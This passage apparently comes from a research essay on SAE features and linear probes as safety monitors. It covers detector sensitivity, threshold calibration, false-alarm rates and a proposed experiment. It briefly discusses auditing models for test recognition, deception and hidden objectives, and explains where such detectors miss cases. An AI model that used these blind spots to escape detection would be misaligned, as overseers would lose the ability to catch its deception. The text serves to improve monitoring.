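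In this work, an active feature gives researchers something to investigate, and a false activation wastes only some time. An inactive feature is harder to use as evidence. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model recognised a conversation as a test, and they check a feature meant to detect this. If the feature never activates falsely and detects 95% of real cases, finding it inactive lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If it detects only half of them, the probability falls only to about 5%.

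The auditors therefore need to know the feature's sensitivity on cases like the one they are studying. Tian and colleagues' measurements do not settle this, because they tested whether common features respond to similar short texts. DeLeeuw and colleagues' game is closer to what an audit needs, because researchers can identify the model's lies from its assigned role and check whether a feature activates on them. If it does not, its inactivity in other cases cannot show that the model is not being deceptive.

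Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolates the behaviour of concern. Researchers then cannot simply train a probe, but they also lack the examples needed to measure a feature's sensitivity. Marks also notes that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline in an auditing exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden objective. An audit that finds something with SAE features may therefore not have needed them.

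Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about the wider field. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for important failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

### Choosing a new cut-off

For a single feature, the simplest remedy is to ignore θ and set an alarm level on the pre-activations. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* already did something like this in 2024 to judge the quality of SAEs. On 61 classification tasks, it fitted a separate one-feature classifier for every feature and kept the best result. Each classifier estimates the probability that the concept is present as

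σ(wz + b)

where z is the feature's pre-activation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and w and b come from labelled examples. If w is positive, the estimate passes 50% at z = −b/w, which can be far below or above the SAE's own threshold. A good score on this test shows that the feature reads a useful direction. It does not show that the feature will be active when its concept is present.

A safety team would usually choose the alarm level from the number of false alarms it can handle. To allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it could collect the feature's pre-activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and set the level at the 100th highest. The team needs harmful examples, which are often scarce, only to measure how many harmful prompts the level catches.

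Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate requires much more data. At a rate of 0.01%, the threshold would depend on the single highest activation among the 10,000 harmless prompts, and another sample could give a very different threshold. The harmless prompts must also resemble real traffic. A team that used only recipes and travel questions would learn little about how the feature responds to crime novels or chemistry homework.

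Linear probes have the same problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. A probe trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well on two models derived from it, even though the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper advises users to reset the threshold and measure false alarms on their own data.

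Changing the threshold also can't fix a feature that measures the wrong direction or covers only part of a concept. In either case, a team needs to combine features, as the DeepMind researchers did. Reducing each feature to on or off is less promising, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from it.

When labelled examples are available, a linear probe is usually the better starting point. It needs no SAE and takes almost no extra compute once the model has processed the text. If more compute is available, Tillman and Mossing recommend adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and reading the activations after it. This method needed the least training data and generalised well. SAE features remain useful for checking what a detector has learned. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their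 dataset contained questions, and they corrected the data before training their probes.

### A test that could separate the causes

OpenAI's comparison used groups of features and one shared threshold. No published safety trial seems to compare outputs with pre-activations for single JumpReLU features, which each have their own learned threshold. The DeepMind task would suit such a test because the researchers already have familiar and unfamiliar prompts and a probe that is almost perfect on both.

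They could choose the best features on the training prompts, then run several detectors on the same tokens:

| Comparison | What a large difference would mean |
|---|---|
| A feature's output against its pre-activation | The threshold removes useful information |
| The old alarm level against one reset on labelled data | The threshold is in the wrong place for this task |
| The best feature's pre-activation against a linear probe | No single feature reads the right direction |
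| A probe on the reconstruction against one on the original activations | The SAE as a whole discards useful information |

Researchers should choose features separately for outputs and pre-activations. If they selected only features with good outputs, they would exclude those with badly wrong thresholds, which a new cut-off could help most. They should also report single-token results alongside pooled ones, because pooling hides near misses whenever another token crosses the threshold.

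Researchers could then sort the pre-activations of the harmful prompts that a feature misses, as Bolik and colleagues did for nouns, but with narrower bands below θ. Doing the same for harmless prompts would show how many a lower cut-off would wrongly flag. If 30% of missed harmful prompts but only 1% of harmless ones fall between 0.8θ and θ, lowering the cut-off to 0.8θ would catch that 30% while wrongly flagging another 1% of harmless prompts. If both shares are 30%, the lower cut-off would pick out the missed harmful prompts no better than chance.
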